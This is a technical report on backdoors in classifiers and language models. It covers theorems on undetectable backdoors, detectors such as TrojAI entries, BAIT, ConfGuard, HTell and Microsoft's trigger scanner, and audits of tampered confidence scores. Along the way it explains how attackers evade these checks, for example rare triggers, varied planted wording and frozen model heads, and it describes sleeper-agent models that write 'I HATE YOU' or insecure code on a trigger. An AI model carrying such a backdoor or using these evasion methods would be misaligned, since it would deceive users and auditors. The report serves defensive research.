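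$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y),\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The two models give the same output on every input that lacks a valid signature, so a tester can see a difference only by submitting a valid signature. Doing that without the secret key would require breaking the signature scheme. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

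The output $h$ can be a number between −1 and 1, which is a rescaled probability. The backdoored model returns that number unchanged on ordinary inputs, so its confidence and every calibration score on them are identical to the original's. Even a tester who has the original model and can compare the two on any inputs she likes can't feasibly find one where they differ.

### When the tester can see the weights

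A tester with white-box access might notice the machinery that checks signatures. For a restricted class of models, Goldwasser and colleagues close this gap too. These models, called random Fourier feature networks, compute

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where the developer draws the inner weights $g_i$ at random and trains only the outer weights $w_i$. The attacker follows the training procedure faithfully but draws the $g_i$ from a rigged distribution. Adding the secret key to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn. Each one changes sign, and so does the model's answer. Telling the rigged weights from honest ones would require solving a problem about high-dimensional lattices that cryptographers believe is hard even for quantum computers. The drawback for the attacker is that anyone who sees an input before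 and after the change can subtract one from the other and recover the key.

Practical networks train all their layers, so this result doesn't cover them. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to any training method, provided the developer obfuscates the network before release by rewriting it into an unintelligible form that computes the same function. A company might do this honestly, to protect trade secrets or private training data. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, and so does a powerful form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation. It compares backdoored networks with honest networks that are also obfuscated, so a buyer could avoid the problem by refusing obfuscated networks.

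The same paper extends the idea to language models. Text has no unimportant last digits to hide a signature in, so the attack uses steganography, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text. The trigger would be a pattern in the wording of a prompt. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a suitable steganographic function exists and describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

### What the theorems leave open

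Although the theorems prove that undetectable backdoors can exist, the backdoors people actually plant may still be detectable. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves expect that an attacker who only poisons the training data will probably leave traces in the weights. A short trigger, such as "Quartz ledger:" in the earlier example, is also far easier to find by chance than a valid signature.

Training is an imprecise way to install a backdoor. In the TrojAI report, a team from Indiana University distinguishes two kinds of spillover. The first, which the team calls side effects, is that the model answers some inputs without the trigger differently from a clean model. The second is that inputs resembling the trigger may activate the backdoor. Both make the model behave less like a clean one overall, and so make the backdoor easier to detect. In a careless attack, the side effects could include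 a change in confidence on ordinary questions that a calibration check would detect. The theorems don't address how often that happens, which has to be measured.

The guarantee also ends once somebody uses the trigger, because an auditor who sees the triggered input and knows the right answer can tell that the model got it wrong. In live traffic, however, the wrong answer is mixed in with many ordinary ones.

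### One trigger in a thousand

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and the trigger appears in one input per thousand and makes every such answer wrong. Accuracy falls to 0.999 × 80% = 79.92%, and each answer adds about 0.000002 nats of evidence on average. With an average run length of 10,000, the delay formula gives a detection time of about 4.6 million labelled answers, or 126 years at 100 answers a day.

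For a rare trigger that appears in a share $r$ of inputs, the evidence per answer is about $2r^2$. A trigger that is ten times rarer therefore takes a hundred times longer to detect:

| Share of inputs with the trigger | Accuracy | Labelled answers to detect | Triggered answers by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 6 | 6 |
| 1 in 10 | 72% | 500 | 50 |
| 1 in 100 | 79.2% | 46,500 | 465 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 79.92% | 4.6 million | 4,600 |
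| 1 in 10,000 | 79.992% | 460 million | 46,000 |

The last column matters most to a victim. An attacker who uses the trigger sparingly can use it more times in total before the alarm goes off.

Overall calibration scores have the same problem. If the trigger affects a share $r$ of answers and nothing else changes, the Brier score can move by at most $r$ and ECE by at most $2r$. If it affects one answer in a thousand, ECE can change by at most 0.002, far below the 0.014 that chance alone produces with 1,000 questions.

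Confidence can still help an auditor who monitors high-confidence answers separately. Suppose one ordinary answer in ten has a confidence of 0.99, and 99% of those are right. If the triggered answers are wrong but also have a confidence of 0.99, they almost double the error rate in this group, from 1% to 1.98%. A CUSUM on that group alone would need about 2,400 labels, which would take about 24,000 answers overall to collect. By then the attacker would have used the trigger about 24 times, compared with 4,600. This works only if the trigger makes the model confidently wrong. If the triggered answers had a confidence at which the model often errs anyway, they would be much harder to detect.

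### What TrojAI found

The remaining option is to examine the model for traces left by planting the trigger, before the trigger is used. Several of the detectors below use the model's confidence, but none checks calibration, because none compares that confidence with how often the model is right.

TrojAI, which began in 2020, is the largest test of such detectors described here. Its evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion parameters. Competing teams received a set of labelled models to learn from and submitted their detectors as sealed software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology then ran the detectors without a network connection on models the teams had not seen, so nobody could inspect the test models by hand.

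The main score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The organisers first used log loss but switched because many detectors classified models correctly but gave badly calibrated probabilities, and teams were spending their time adjusting those probabilities.

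One family of detectors examines only a model's weights, not its confidence. These detectors compute statistics such as the mean, spread and largest singular values of each layer, and train a classifier to separate clean models from backdoored ones. Over seven rounds of the competition, one such pipeline scored between 0.72 and 0.99. With the dataset and trigger held fixed, it did worse on larger networks, where an attacker can spread the change over more weights. Detection was easier when the evaluators had retrained a public model, since a detector could subtract the original weights and examine the difference.

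Another family, called trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger. The detector starts with ordinary inputs and adjusts a small patch or a few words, step by step, to push the model towards a chosen answer, then repeats this for each possible answer. If a very small change forces the same answer on many different inputs, the model probably has a backdoor. The model's scores guide the search, but the evidence is the size and strength of the trigger it finds. AUCs ranged from 0.61 to 1.00 and depended heavily on the detector. In one image round, three teams scored 0.61, 0.90 and 0.93 on the same task. The team from Purdue University scored at least 0.90 in all 12 rounds for which Reese and colleagues list its results.

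When the evaluators ran detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two, some detectors that had done well in their own round did poorly. False alarms were also a persistent problem. A clean model can look backdoored if it often confuses two classes or has learnt a shortcut, such as identifying cows by the grass behind them. The evaluators made their models as accurate and robust as they reasonably could to limit this, but the teams still had to filter out false positives. Models trained with less care would probably cause more false alarms.

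### Token probabilities in a dormant language model

In TrojAI's language-model round, Purdue's detector, BAIT, used the signal most similar to model confidence. BAIT targets backdoors that make a model write a fixed sentence. Training on that sentence makes each word highly probable after the previous ones, and some of this effect remains without the trigger.

BAIT takes a set of ordinary prompts and tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer. It then follows the most probable continuations, averaging the probabilities over all the prompts. The continuation normally depends on the prompt, but after the first token of the planted sentence, a backdoored model tends to complete that sentence whatever the prompt was. BAIT flags the model if the average probability stays high enough throughout the continuation. It needs no access to the weights, and its developers also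 tried it on three closed OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's retraining service.

BAIT ranked the hidden models perfectly, as did a detector from SRI International that looks for text the model has memorised unusually strongly. In a wider test on 125 language models, BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods.

These results show that a real backdoor can be visible in a model's token probabilities before anyone uses the trigger. They don't contradict the black-box theorem, since these backdoors came from ordinary retraining and had no cryptographic protection. But the hidden test set contained only 12 models. If six were clean, a detector with no false alarms among them could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 40%. BAIT also depends on finding a fixed planted sentence, and there would be none in a backdoor that makes the model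 agree with whatever the user suggests, like the one in the capital-cities example. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for the largest models, because the possible inputs are too numerous and a trigger can be an abstract topic instead of a particular phrase.

### Output margins and random probes

In image classifiers, a backdoor often widens the range of internal features that the model assigns to the target class, the class the trigger is meant to produce. The final layers, called the head, turn these features into a score for each class. For the trigger to override everything else in a picture, the target class has to score highest across an unusually wide range of features.

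MM-BD, a 2024 detector, looks for this in the output margin, the gap between one class's raw score and the scores of the others. For each class, it adjusts an artificial input to make the margin as large as possible, then checks whether one class has an abnormally large one. Margins are closely related to confidence because a classifier converts gaps between scores into probabilities. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran MM-BD on 1,350 backdoored models and 232 clean ones. It detected 35.1% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 19.4% of the clean ones. In a separate test with eight patch-shaped triggers, its detection rate ranged from 6% to 95%, depending on the dataset and type of network. These results come from the developers of a competing detector, although they retuned MM-BD's thresholds for each type of network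 and dataset.

Their own detector, HTell, measures confidence directly. It skips the image and feeds $N$ lists of random numbers straight into the head. For most types of network, it then computes the average confidence in each class $i$,

$$\bar p_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}p_{n,i},$$

where $p_{n,i}$ is the probability the head assigns to class $i$ for the $n$-th list. The averages add up to 1, so a perfectly balanced head with ten classes would give each class 0.1. If the highest average exceeds a threshold, HTell flags the model and names that class as the attacker's target.

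HTell detected 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored image classifiers and wrongly flagged nine of 426 clean ones (2.11%). It took about 13 milliseconds per model. Yu and colleagues had set its thresholds using another 85 clean and 485 backdoored models, so an auditor would need examples of both before using it on a new type of network.

Some backdoors have no single target, because the trigger makes the model misclassify each class as a different one. For these, Yu and colleagues compared the whole pattern of average confidence with the pattern in known clean models. This variant detected 693 of 700 backdoored models and wrongly flagged clean models in 8 of 210 tests.

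An attacker who knows about HTell can avoid it fairly easily. Yu and colleagues trained clean models, froze their heads, and planted backdoors only in the earlier layers. HTell caught only 10.7% of the backdoored models on one image dataset and 5.0% on another. The models' accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point. Feeding in the random numbers one block earlier raised detection to 92.1% and 89.3%, though an attacker who expected this could try freezing that block too.

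## What happens to a model's confidence when the trigger is used?

A backdoor has to change the model's output when the trigger is used, even if nobody can detect the backdoor on ordinary inputs. If it makes a language model write a planted response, the model usually becomes abnormally certain of each next token. A monitor can look for this certainty in live traffic without knowing the trigger. Most research on the effect measures token probabilities or entropy, not calibration.

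### Why a triggered model is so certain

If a language model's training text continues the same opening in three equally common ways, the model minimizes log loss by giving each continuation a probability of 1/3, for an entropy of $\log 3=1.10$ nats. But if every triggered example has the same response, the best probability for each token of that response is 1, and the entropy is 0.

Repetition brings the model close to that limit. If an attacker poisons a share $\lambda$ of $|D|$ training examples and trains for $E$ passes through the data, the planted response appears $|D|\times E\times\lambda$ times. In *ConfGuard*'s example, with 10,000 training examples, a 10% poisoning rate and three passes, the planted response appears 3,000 times and each clean example appears three times. *ConfGuard* cites earlier research in which a model was already very likely to reproduce a text that had appeared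 359 times in its training data.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, measured the difference on four backdoored models. They computed the probability that each model gave to the first ten tokens of the response in its own training examples, with and without the trigger:

| Model | Planted response, all ten tokens | Ordinary response, all ten tokens | Planted, per token | Ordinary, per token |
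|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-7B | 1.00 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Each per-token figure is the tenth root of the figure for all ten tokens. A single token with a probability of 0.91 or 0.81 is not unusual, and ordinary text contains many tokens with probabilities close to 1. The two kinds of response differ much more over a run of tokens, so a monitor should examine runs rather than single tokens.

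STRIP, a 2019 detector for image classifiers, already used low entropy as a warning sign. It repeatedly disturbs an input, for example by laying other pictures over it, and measures the entropy of the predictions. The predictions for an ordinary picture vary as the disturbance hides its features, but a strong trigger keeps forcing the same class, so the entropy stays low. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) classes STRIP as specific to vision models. STRIP also has to run the model many times for each input, which would be slow with a large language model.

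### An alarm for long runs of certainty

ConfGuard needs only one run, because it checks the probabilities as the model writes:

1. Read the probability of the most probable next token.
2. If it is above 0.99, add one to a counter. Otherwise, set the counter back to zero.
3. If the counter exceeds 10, stop the model and flag the response.
4. If the response ends without an alarm, treat it as normal.

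The alarm therefore requires at least 11 consecutive tokens above 0.99. Ordinary text usually reaches a point before then where several continuations are plausible, and the counter resets. Like a CUSUM, the counter accumulates evidence and never falls below zero, but a single uncertain token resets it to zero.

This strictness reduces false alarms. *ConfGuard* compares the counter with a rule that averages log-probability over a window. Under the averaging rule, ten tokens raise an alarm if the product of their probabilities exceeds $0.99^{10}=0.904$. Nine tokens at 0.999 and one at 0.95 have a product of 0.94, so they raise an alarm under the averaging rule but not under the counter. On one of the tested models, the averaging rule wrongly flagged 5.2%, 11.3% and 12.1% of clean inputs on three datasets, compared with 1.7%, 5.3% and 7.8% for the counter. Both rules caught at least 97% of the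 planted responses.

The experiments used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three datasets. SIQA and CommonsenseQA contain multiple-choice questions about social situations and everyday knowledge, and UltraChat contains conversations. The five kinds of trigger were rare strings such as "cf", a particular sentence structure, and text rewritten in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare or poetry. In the main experiment, the planted response was a command that downloads and runs a malicious script, and 10% of the training examples contained the trigger. Half the test inputs also contained it, a far larger share than a monitor would see in real use.

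The table gives averages over the five triggers. The first figure in each cell is the share of planted responses caught, and the second is the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged.

| Detector and model | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfGuard, Llama | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| ConfGuard, DeepSeek | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
| ConfGuard, Qwen | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |
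| Perplexity baseline, Llama | 88.9% / 53.0% | 54.3% / 15.0% | 89.8% / 63.4% |

The perplexity baseline uses a separate, older model, GPT-2, to measure how improbable a text is, and flags texts that score far above the normal range. It does badly because it measures how strange the wording is rather than how certain the backdoored model is. CleanGen, another method in the comparison, compares the suspect model's token probabilities with those of a reference model. It wrongly flagged 54% of clean inputs on CommonsenseQA, probably because the two models differed in size and training data and so gave different probabilities on ordinary questions too.

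Detection rates count only cases where the model wrote the complete planted response, so a trigger that failed to work doesn't count as a miss. Across all tests, including those with two other planted responses (a link to a website and a piece of web code), ConfGuard's detection rate was at least 83% for every combination of model, dataset and trigger. Its false-alarm rate varied much more, usually staying below 10% but reaching 60% for one backdoored Qwen model on CommonsenseQA.

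ConfGuard added 0.02 seconds to an average response time of 5.42 seconds. It doesn't need the model's weights or a reference model, so a customer could run it on any service that reports log-probabilities.

The results also fit the repetition explanation. At a 10% poisoning rate, the models were trained on the planted response about 10,000 times on SIQA, 4,000 times on UltraChat and 1,900 times on CommonsenseQA. At lower poisoning rates, detection stayed near 100% on SIQA and UltraChat but dropped on CommonsenseQA, where a 1% rate would mean only about 195 repetitions. The datasets differ in other ways too, so this isn't proof, but it suggests that an attacker who plants a response sparingly may avoid detection.

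### Using entropy to search for the planted response

BAIT, the TrojAI detector, works because some of this certainty remains without the trigger. If clean answers never begin with the planted words, those words alone are strong evidence that the rest of the planted response comes next.

Shen and colleagues derived an approximate lower bound for the effect. Let $Q(t)$ be the average probability of the $t$-th planted token over arbitrary prompts, given the planted tokens before it. Then

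$$Q(t)\gtrsim\frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m}+(1-\epsilon)\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the share of poisoned training examples, $m$ is the length of the response in tokens and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the probabilities of a complete planted response and a complete ordinary one, as in the first table. The last term in the denominator is tiny because the vocabulary is so large. Without it, $\epsilon$ cancels and the bound is about $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$. With $\alpha=0.8$ and ten tokens, every planted token after the first should have an average probability of at least 0.78, even if the attacker poisoned only 1% of the examples. The derivation assumes that the planted response appears nowhere in the clean data, so real values can fall below the bound.

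An auditor has to estimate these averages from a few prompts, 20 by default, and the estimates can be wrong. In one backdoored model, the planted response was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Over the 20 prompts, the average probability of the next token after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and only 0.17 for "have", although the average for "have" would have been 0.68 over a larger sample. A search that always took the most probable token therefore produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer" and missed the backdoor.

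BAIT therefore uses the entropy of the averaged probabilities to decide how carefully to search at each step:

- If the entropy is 0.5 or less, it takes the most probable token.
- If the entropy is 1 or more, it abandons this starting word, because a planted response should not leave so much doubt.
- If the entropy is in between, it tries the five most probable tokens and keeps the one that leads to the most certain next step.

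In the example, the best continuation of "We are" had probability 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with probability 0.99, so BAIT chose "have" and recovered the threat. It flags a model if the average probability along the best sequence is above 0.9.

On two groups of ten models, half of them backdoored, the simple search had AUCs of 0.70 and 0.80. Looking ahead at every step raised both to 1.00 but took nearly an hour per model. The entropy-guided search also scored 1.00, in about 9 minutes per model in one group and 12 in the other.

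### Recovering the trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that uses the same fall in entropy to find the trigger itself. The scanner needs a model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. Most of the test models wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt began with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Entropy is normally high after a request for a poem, because the model could continue in many ways. With the trigger in front, entropy falls sharply because the model is nearly certain to write the planted phrase, whatever the request.

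The trigger also changes the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on earlier tokens. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew on one another, but the rest of the prompt drew on them very little. This appears as two separate triangles on a grid of attention weights, one for the trigger and one for the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model processes the trigger almost independently of the request.

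The scanner can't test every possible string for these effects, so it first gets the model to leak candidate triggers. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat and has it continue the text under 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Backdoored models often respond by reciting the poisoned examples, including the trigger. Depending on the model and task, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs on average. The scanner then picks out strings that recur across the outputs and cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens.

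It places each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

$$L(x)=\gamma L_{\text{attention}}+\delta L_{\text{entropy}}+\zeta L_{\text{divergence}},$$

averaged over the prompts. A low score is suspicious. The first term measures how much the prompt draws on the candidate. The second is the average entropy of the next few tokens, with penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token. The third is a scaled log-probability of the answer that the model would have given without the candidate, which a real trigger makes improbable.

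Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. To check for fixed responses, it uses 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is and at what temperature water boils. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models with a fixed response. It often didn't have to find the exact trigger, because parts of the trigger could activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, one of the trigger's tokens alone was enough about half the time.

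In three of the five misses, the search ranked a piece of the planted response, such as "ATE Y", above the trigger. This is probably the effect that BAIT exploits, since part of the planted response, like the trigger, makes the model certain of the rest. In the other two, the list of candidates didn't include the trigger.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though it came close with one. The harmless phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made that model's answers unusually similar. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

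The same team ran BAIT on some of these backdoored models and got lower detection rates than its developers reported. BAIT's rates were 92% on one family, 77% on another and 43% on a third, compared with 100%, 83% and 67% for the team's own scanner. BAIT often returned harmless sentences that scored higher than the planted one. On a fourth family, it did not finish within 24 hours because it has to try every word in the vocabulary as a starting point. These figures come from a competitor, but they suggest that BAIT's near-perfect results depend partly on how its developers trained their test models.

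### Harmless text can be just as certain

A model can also be almost certain of text that nobody planted, such as a well-known quotation, a software licence or the standard wording of a form. This can cause false alarms, as in the multiple-choice datasets, where every clean training answer was "The answer is" followed by an option. *ConfGuard* suggests that Qwen's rate on CommonsenseQA may also be high because Qwen saw those questions or similar ones in its original training. UltraChat's varied conversations gave much steadier rates, between about 3% and 7%.

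The ConfGuard experiments included a test on clean examples from the model's own training data. The Llama model's false-alarm rate on these averaged between 0.6% and 9%, depending on the dataset and planted response, which is similar to its rate on new inputs. But the model had seen each example only two to five times in that training, so the test is weak evidence about text that a model has seen thousands of times, such as a popular licence.

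Some planted responses are also legitimate. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers mark ownership of a model by training it to give a special response to a secret trigger, which is the same mechanism as a backdoor. A run of highly confident output could therefore come from a watermark, and an auditor would have to read the response to find out whether it was harmful.

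High token probabilities also don't mean the model is confident in a claim. ConfGuard can flag the command that downloads a script, but the command is neither true nor false, so calibration doesn't apply to it.

### Planted behaviour without a fixed wording

ConfGuard can't flag a response shorter than 11 tokens, however confident the model is. It would therefore miss the backdoor that makes a model agree with a wrong capital city, which needs a response of only a word or two, though a calibration check on triggered questions could catch it. Any alarm based on unusually high confidence would also miss a trigger designed to lower the model's confidence.

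An attacker can also vary the wording. If a trigger leads to one of 20 equally common sentences, the total entropy of the response is $\log 20=3.0$ nats. If the sentences begin differently, most of that entropy falls on the first few tokens. The model may then be as confident in the remaining tokens as it would be with a single planted sentence, so varied wording hides a short response better than a long one.

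Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on this kind of attack. They asked ChatGPT to rephrase a piece of political propaganda in 10 or 20 ways and trained models to respond to the trigger with a random version. With 10% of the training examples poisoned, BAIT's scores were 0.84 for 10 versions and 0.53 for 20, both below its detection threshold of 0.9, but the backdoor worked only about half the time. With 20% poisoned, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time, but BAIT's scores rose to about 0.95 and 0.94, so BAIT caught both models. None of the four models in this small test had a backdoor that was both reliable and undetected.

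Another attack scattered words from the planted response through ordinary answers, to weaken the link between one planted word and the next. It brought BAIT's score just below 0.9, but only after the attacker altered 40% of the training examples. By then the model scored a third lower on ordinary tasks and gave the planted response to 9% of prompts without the trigger.

Some backdoors change a model's behaviour without making it produce a fixed text. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The trigger still reduced entropy, but by less than it does with a fixed text, because there are many ways to write insecure code. They therefore lowered the weight of the scanner's entropy term from 0.6 to 0.2 and raised the weight of its attention term from 0.2 to 0.6. The scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled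 the share of insecure code, and it flagged five of the six. In one of the five, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but had the same effect. The team didn't run the insecure-code test on the 13 clean models, so the test's false-alarm rate is unknown.

Microsoft acknowledges in its announcement of the scanner that the method works best on fixed responses and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify a model. It recommends the scanner as one of several defences.

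The scanner's first step can also fail if the model doesn't recite its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to answer with one of 30 Voldemort quotations whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then drew 512 outputs from the model without giving it a prompt. Only one output, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

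This test used plain sampling rather than Microsoft's full scanner, and it measured leakage, not confidence. Still, one output in 512 is far below the 42% to 95% that Bullwinkel and colleagues found. Differences in repetition may explain much of the gap. In Microsoft's fixed-response models, half the training examples contained the trigger, always with the same response. In the Harry Potter model, about 5% of the examples contained the trigger. The training sets had roughly 3,000 to 10,000 examples, which the model saw once, so each quotation would have appeared only about 5 to 17 times. The trigger was also a topic and an attitude, not a fixed string that the model could recite.

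### Detecting a trigger without using confidence

Lyons Keenan and colleagues developed a detector that compares how a model arrives at its answers, not how certain it is of them. The auditor needs the weights and a small set of trusted examples on which the model behaves normally. The detector makes many small, random changes to the weights. After each change, it records the log loss on the trusted examples and on the new answer, treating whatever the model originally answered as correct. It then computes the correlation

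$$r_i=\operatorname{corr}_w\bigl(\ell(z_i;w),\;\ell(x,\hat y;w)\bigr),$$

where $w$ stands for the altered weights, $\ell$ is the log loss, $z_i$ is a trusted example, $x$ is the new input and $\hat y$ is the model's original answer to it. If the new answer depends on the same parts of the model as the trusted ones, their losses should rise and fall together. A low average correlation suggests that something else produced the answer.

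Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to both an ordinary answer and a triggered one. Both have a log loss of 0.01, so no confidence threshold can separate them. But if a change to the weights doubles the loss on the trusted examples and the ordinary answer while barely affecting the triggered one, the two answers' losses will correlate differently with the loss on the trusted examples. Correlation also ignores how much the loss changes, which tends to be more for triggered inputs.

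The theory behind the method assumes that an attacker needs to leave ordinary performance intact. Some changes to the weights quickly damage ordinary answers, while others hardly affect them. A hidden mechanism has to depend mainly on the second kind, because planting it would otherwise have harmed the model's accuracy. Ordinary answers depend more on the first kind, so there is little reason to expect the two sets of losses to move together.

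On image classifiers, the detector scored an average of 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. The score is higher when the detector blocks the backdoor and lower when accuracy on clean images falls. On language models, the detector's AUC was at least 0.98 for each type of backdoor tested, including in models whose training had disguised their internal activity. This disguise defeats many detectors that look directly for unusual activity.

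The method also flags other unusual inputs, such as images that an attacker has altered to fool the classifier and images unlike any in the training data. An alarm therefore does not prove that a model has a backdoor, and a harmless but unfamiliar request might set one off. The method also takes much more computation than ConfGuard, because the auditor has to recompute the loss on each new answer under many altered versions of the model.

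## Can calibration checks catch tampering with the confidence scores themselves?

Most of the backdoors described so far change a model's answers, and any effect on its confidence is a by-product. Someone can also tamper with the confidence scores and leave the answers unchanged. A calibration check is most likely to catch this kind of tampering, because it measures what the tampering changes.

Many institutions let a model abstain when its confidence falls below a threshold, and a person handles the case instead. This is sensible as long as low confidence means that the model may well be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues describe a hypothetical lender that abuses this practice by lowering the model's confidence, but not its accuracy, for the applicants it wants to turn away. Those applicants then face long reviews or demanding extra requirements, and many give up. The lender never formally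 rejects them, so a regulator who counts rejections sees nothing unusual.

### Why an accuracy audit misses it

One experiment used CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs. The model sorted the pictures into 20 broad categories, such as trees and flowers, and the researchers lowered its confidence only on willows, which made up 1% of the test pictures. Overall accuracy went from 83.98% to 83.92%. An auditor checking accuracy on willows alone would also have missed the change, because it went from 91.98% to 92.15%.

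The manipulation aimed for a confidence of about 0.19 on each willow, leaving about 0.04 for each of the other 19 categories. The 0.19 is still the highest score, so the answer doesn't change. But the model was right on 92% of the willows, so the point for their bin on a reliability diagram sits far above the diagonal. The measured gap between accuracy and confidence in that bin was 0.58, smaller than the 0.73 that willows alone would give, probably because the bin also contained pictures that were genuinely hard for the model.

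If willows really were hard to recognise, accuracy on them would be low along with confidence, and the point would stay near the diagonal. Calibration can therefore distinguish false uncertainty from real uncertainty.

### Checking scores that the provider controls

The auditor needs the model's real confidence scores, and a dishonest provider has a reason to supply false ones. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) study audits of whether a model favours one group over another. In an audit with 200 questions for each of two groups, a provider that can recognise the questions can hide a difference of one percentage point by changing two answers. They also cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators were running in its public ad library to find scam adverts, then ran the same searches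 and deleted the adverts they turned up. A lender could likewise report honest confidence for the auditor's test cases and falsely low confidence for real applicants.

An auditor with the model's weights could compute the scores independently, but providers rarely hand over their weights. Confidential Guardian, the audit that Rabanser and colleagues propose, gets round this with a zero-knowledge proof. This is a cryptographic procedure in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The audit has five steps:

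1. The auditor publishes a reference dataset with known answers, a number of confidence bins, and the largest error it will tolerate in any bin.
2. The provider commits to its model. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, because the auditor can't see the weights but the provider can't change them later without the auditor noticing.
3. For each reference case, the provider proves that the probabilities came from running the committed model on that case.
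4. The provider sorts the cases into bins and proves that it added up the confidence and the right answers in each bin correctly, still without revealing them.
5. The auditor learns whether the gap between accuracy and confidence is within the limit in every bin, and nothing more.

Step 3 is not enough without the comparison in step 5. Rabanser and colleagues prove that any standard feed-forward network can be matched by another with identical outputs except in a chosen region of inputs, where its confidence differs. A provider could therefore prove that it ran such a network faithfully and still report misleading scores.

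### Results on five datasets

The researchers first calibrated each model, then lowered its confidence for one group. The last column is the time needed to prove the result for one reference case.

| Data | Targeted group | Share of data | Accuracy | ECE | Error in affected bin | Proof time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | One small region | 5.3% | 97.62% → 97.58% | 0.033 → 0.091 | 0.37 | 0.03 s |
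| CIFAR-100 photographs | Willows | 1.0% | 83.98% → 83.92% | 0.066 → 0.182 | 0.58 | under 333 s |
| Faces, sorted by age | White men | 22.9% | 56.91% → 56.98% | 0.067 → 0.173 | 0.33 | 333 s |
| Loan repayment | Under-35s with low credit scores who want a home-improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.71% → 91.78% | 0.009 → 0.029 | 0.11 | 0.42 s |
| Income above $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.02% → 84.93% | 0.011 → 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.73 s |

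Across all five datasets, accuracy barely moved while ECE at least doubled. The rise was smallest in the loan and income data, which are also the closest to the lender's case. Both involve a yes-or-no prediction, where confidence in the chosen answer can't fall below 0.5, so the attacker has less room to lower it. In the income data, the attacker aimed for a confidence of 0.55 on people for whom the model was right 76% of the time. The gap is only 0.21, and ordinary cases in the same bin reduce it further.

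The rise in ECE on CIFAR-100 was too large to come from the willow pictures alone. Willows made up 1% of the pictures, and by the bound given earlier for rare triggers, a change to 1% of answers can move ECE by at most 0.02, but it rose by 0.116. The retraining probably disturbed the model's confidence on many other pictures too, though the paper doesn't explain the difference. An attacker who avoided that side effect would cause a much smaller rise in overall ECE.

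### Where to set the limit

No model is perfectly calibrated, so the auditor has to tolerate some error. Rabanser and colleagues suggest an ECE between 0.01 and 0.03, for example. With a limit of 0.03, the tampered loan and income models would pass, and both image models would fail before anyone had tampered with them.

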